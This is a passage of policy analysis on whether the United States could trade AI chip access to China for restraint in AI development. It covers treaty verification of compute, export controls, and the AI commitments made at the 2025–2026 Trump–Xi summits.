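Expecting the reward to lose its value can undermine the exchange before the loss happens. If both sides knew the date on which foreign chips would become worthless to China, China would have nothing to lose by breaking out just before it. The threat to cut off access would fail then and, by the same reasoning, in each earlier period, so the exchange could collapse. An uncertain date does less damage. Suppose access has a 20 per cent chance of becoming worthless each year. A government with a δ of 0.9 then behaves as if its δ were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, still above the 0.63 it needs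 if it already has delivered chips. At 35 per cent, its effective δ drops to about 0.59, and the exchange fails.

Other countries have fewer alternatives. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei postponed global sales of its AI chips. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's cloud business was offering customers abroad remote use of the Ascend 950. As long as chips are scarce in China, this remote service can replace American compute for some customers but not for many large ones. An exchange is therefore more likely to bind a country with no chip industry than to bind China.

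### What the other side has to see

A supplier can't punish a breach it doesn't notice, and an AI breach can be quick. If the chips at Horinger ran at half their rated speed, they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. A satellite photograph would arrive too late, so inspectors would need to continuously monitor how the owners of large data centres use their chips.

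Satellites are more useful for finding the data centres. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's power supply from the cooling equipment on its roofs, and took water vapour and turning fans as signs that buildings were in operation. But their 90 per cent interval for its computing capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images don't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

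Scher and colleagues want to know where existing chips are, where new ones go, and what their owners use them for. Their treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Keeping a group above that limit anywhere else would be a breach, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what it had computed. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so secret training on a group within the limit would be very slow.

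That protection would weaken as training methods improved. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After four more years at that pace, 16 H100s could train in under three weeks a model that would take them four years today. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to observe than a data centre. To monitor it, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

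Someone also has to decide that a breach has occurred. Under the draft treaty, an executive council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its own intelligence. The Iran agreement avoided this problem by letting a single party trigger the return of UN sanctions. A certification body like the one Trager and colleagues propose would at least give all governments the same public signal, if powerful members could not stop it from withdrawing a certificate.

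### Refusing access altogether

Supporters of strict export controls think the United States should withhold its best chips from China instead of using them as a reward. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would be enough for some 37 data centres the size of Horinger. Chinese companies could use the chips to catch up with American ones, and the United States could not take them back.

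Refusing access doesn't depend on anyone's promise. It limits what China can do even if China values the future too little to keep an agreement, or expects a lasting lead from breaking one. It also needs less inspection than a treaty, though officials still have to catch smugglers.

But a country that can't earn access through restraint has no access to lose if it abandons restraint. Export controls reduce the number of chips it has without giving it a reason to use them carefully. They also encourage it to build its own industry, and Shan and Patel mention pressure from inside and outside China for a fully domestic one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict and has held back an international framework for AI safety. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms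 control agreements while competing in nuclear technology. But those agreements limited weapons that both countries already had, and neither country needed to supply the other with the means of making more.

The choice depends largely on how likely the exchange is to hold and how much harm a breach would do. Suppose an unrestrained rival using only its own chips does the supplier 4 units of harm, a rival that breaks its promise using imported chips does 10, and a rival that keeps its promise does none. Selling chips in return for restraint is then better than refusing only if the chance of compliance is above 60 per cent. If the supplier offered remote computing instead, and a breach did only 5 units of harm, a chance above 20 per cent would be enough.

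A government can also refuse access to some countries and offer it to others with conditions, as O'Keefe and Scher et al. both propose. Export controls make the offer valuable, since no country would accept limits on AI in exchange for chips it could already buy. The same controls push China to replace those chips, so if Shan and Patel are right about DeepSeek, an American offer in 2028 would secure less restraint than the same offer in 2026.

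## How far have the United States and China tied AI commitments to trade and chips?

The United States has already traded access to chips for concessions from China, but it asked for minerals and money rather than restraint in AI. The two governments have made modest commitments on AI at summits where they also bargained over tariffs. Their published accounts of those summits include no condition linking the AI commitments to trade or chips.

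### How minerals became an answer to tariffs

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in several steps to 145 per cent, and China raised its own on American goods to 125 per cent. China had much less trade to tax. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* puts the American goods trade deficit with China at $295.4 billion in 2024, the largest with any country. So China also retaliated on another issue, and on 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets found in cars, missiles and hard drives. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and in May a shortage of magnets forced Ford to halt a Chicago car plant for a week.

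In Geneva that month, the two governments each cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. They soon accused each other of breaking the truce. American officials warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate export rules. China said this warning undermined the agreement. The United States complained that China was approving rare-earth exports too slowly, and in late May it stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its approvals and the United States let the software sales resume.

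The software ban was enforcement linkage, but the governments had not agreed beforehand on this penalty or on how quickly China had to issue licences. Each could therefore believe that the other had cheated first.

In July, the United States said it would lift its block on sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called this part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, although the administration had earlier said that such controls were not negotiable. China's promise concerned magnets, not how it would develop or use AI. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

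In August the United States extended the truce to 10 November 2025, keeping a 10 per cent tariff in place, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025). The next escalation began on 29 September, when the United States extended its export controls on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of, a change known as the affiliates rule. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials and required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

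Trump and President Xi Jinping called off most of this in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*, the United States kept its higher tariffs suspended and delayed the affiliates rule until 10 November 2026. It also suspended measures against Chinese shipping.

The two governments described China's side of the deal differently. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed rare-earth controls. China's commerce ministry announced only that it would suspend the October controls for a year.

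The Busan truce links issues in practice, because each side can restore its restrictions if the other does. But the two sides had announced much of what they gave up only in the previous five weeks. A government can create this kind of leverage by announcing new restrictions before any talks, even if the other side hasn't broken a commitment. Chinese experts cited in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) urge Washington to stop using new restrictions this way, though China's October controls had served the same purpose.

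### The chips China did not take

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip than the H20, if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. China's government did not have to limit its AI in return.

Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the United States later cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. If all ten had ordered the maximum, they would have bought about 750,000 chips, enough for about nine data centres the size of Huawei's site at Horinger. An American trade official said very few had been delivered by July, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

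Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a compatible explanation in November, saying that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was trying to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies may still want the H200, but as long as their government rejects it, a threat to stop sales gives that government little reason to keep a promise.

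Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres abroad, but on 15 November the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting this too. Data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because the chips might end up in China.

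The United States thus restricted one of the easiest rewards to withdraw, without offering China a way to earn it back through restraint in AI. In its announcement, the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls. The bureau didn't accuse China there of breaking an agreement, so the rule is a unilateral restriction, not a linked punishment.

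### AI at the Beijing and Washington summits

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it, and the American trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up, according to Stan. The meeting therefore produced no AI commitment that trade could enforce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, and new boards for trade and investment, but mentions neither AI nor chips. China's commerce ministry also announced mutual tariff cuts, which the American account did not mention, as Fortune (2026) noted.

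The September summit in Washington went further. Shortly before it, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments' statements include these commitments.

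The governments also extended the truce by two months and agreed to keep working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes passages of the American fact sheet that list the AI channel, the tariff cuts and the rare-earth talks as separate items, with no stated condition connecting them. This was at most negotiation linkage, and showing even that would require evidence that one side accepted the AI channel to get something on trade.

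The AI commitments also required little of either side. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. A government that did not report an incident might therefore break no promise, so a trade penalty would make little difference.

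The trade promises were more specific, but the United States was willing to overlook some shortfalls. Nearly a year after Busan, the two sides were still working to bring rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". Bessent said that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The United States extended the truce anyway. It may have thought the shortfalls too small to punish, or the threat of China restricting rare-earth supplies may have deterred it from carrying out its own threat to restore tariffs.

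### What happened in November

On 9 November, the day before the truce was due to expire, China formally extended its side to 10 January 2027. It continued to suspend a 24 per cent tariff on American goods but kept a 10 per cent tariff in place, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). Ma reports that the United States again postponed the affiliates rule and its shipping measures. Neither extension is known to depend on the other side's actions on AI.

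Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on remote computing took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The meeting went ahead despite the new restriction, but this is weak evidence that China treats chips and diplomacy separately. China may have cared more about the summit than the restriction, or it may have been saving its response for the next round of trade talks.

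The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview he spoke more narrowly of "major" military actions and operations, so it is unclear how much the understanding covers. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi publicly called for keeping AI under human control, which is consistent with Bessent's account but much less specific. In November 2024, both governments had published a narrower statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

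Neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding would be hard to enforce through trade even if the governments wanted to, because a country usually can't tell from outside whether an officer or a computer program approved another country's military operation.

It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue met as planned. On 10 November, Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, with an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. AsiaOne's report of his interview after the summit covers the military understanding but does not mention a session of the dialogue.

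### If the trade truce fails

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. If they let it expire in January, the direct effect on AI would come through export controls:

| Arrangement | Known condition | If the truce ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the affiliates rule | Part of the truce | The rule could take effect and cut more Chinese firms off from American technology |
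| H200 licences | Payment to the American government | No automatic change |
| Limits on remote computing | None that China could meet | Already in force |
| AI incident channel and dialogue | None | No automatic change, but either side could stop taking part |
| Understanding on military AI | None | No automatic change, but either side could disown it |

Even without a formal link, disputes over other issues could cause the safety arrangements to break down. After Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change. The two countries did not agree to resume high-level military talks until November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Both disputes were about Taiwan, which China may take more seriously than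 tariffs. An earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went ahead on the day President Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

Bessent has come closest to separating AI safety from the wider rivalry. He said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, but he was not speaking about the incident channel or about what would happen if the truce ended. The two governments gave AI its own dialogue instead of assigning it to the Board of Trade, but neither has publicly promised to keep the incident channel open during a trade dispute.

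The same officials also handle both trade and AI. Bessent negotiates the truce with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and he pursued the AI channel in the same round of meetings before the Washington summit. According to BIS, his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote computing. If the truce collapsed, the people responsible for the AI talks would therefore be directly involved.

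A channel outside the trade dispute would need its own staff, and both sides would have to commit to answering it even when other talks stopped. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Like the fishing neighbours' coastguard hotline, the channel would be more useful for clearing up false alarms, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI agent, than as a threat in trade talks.
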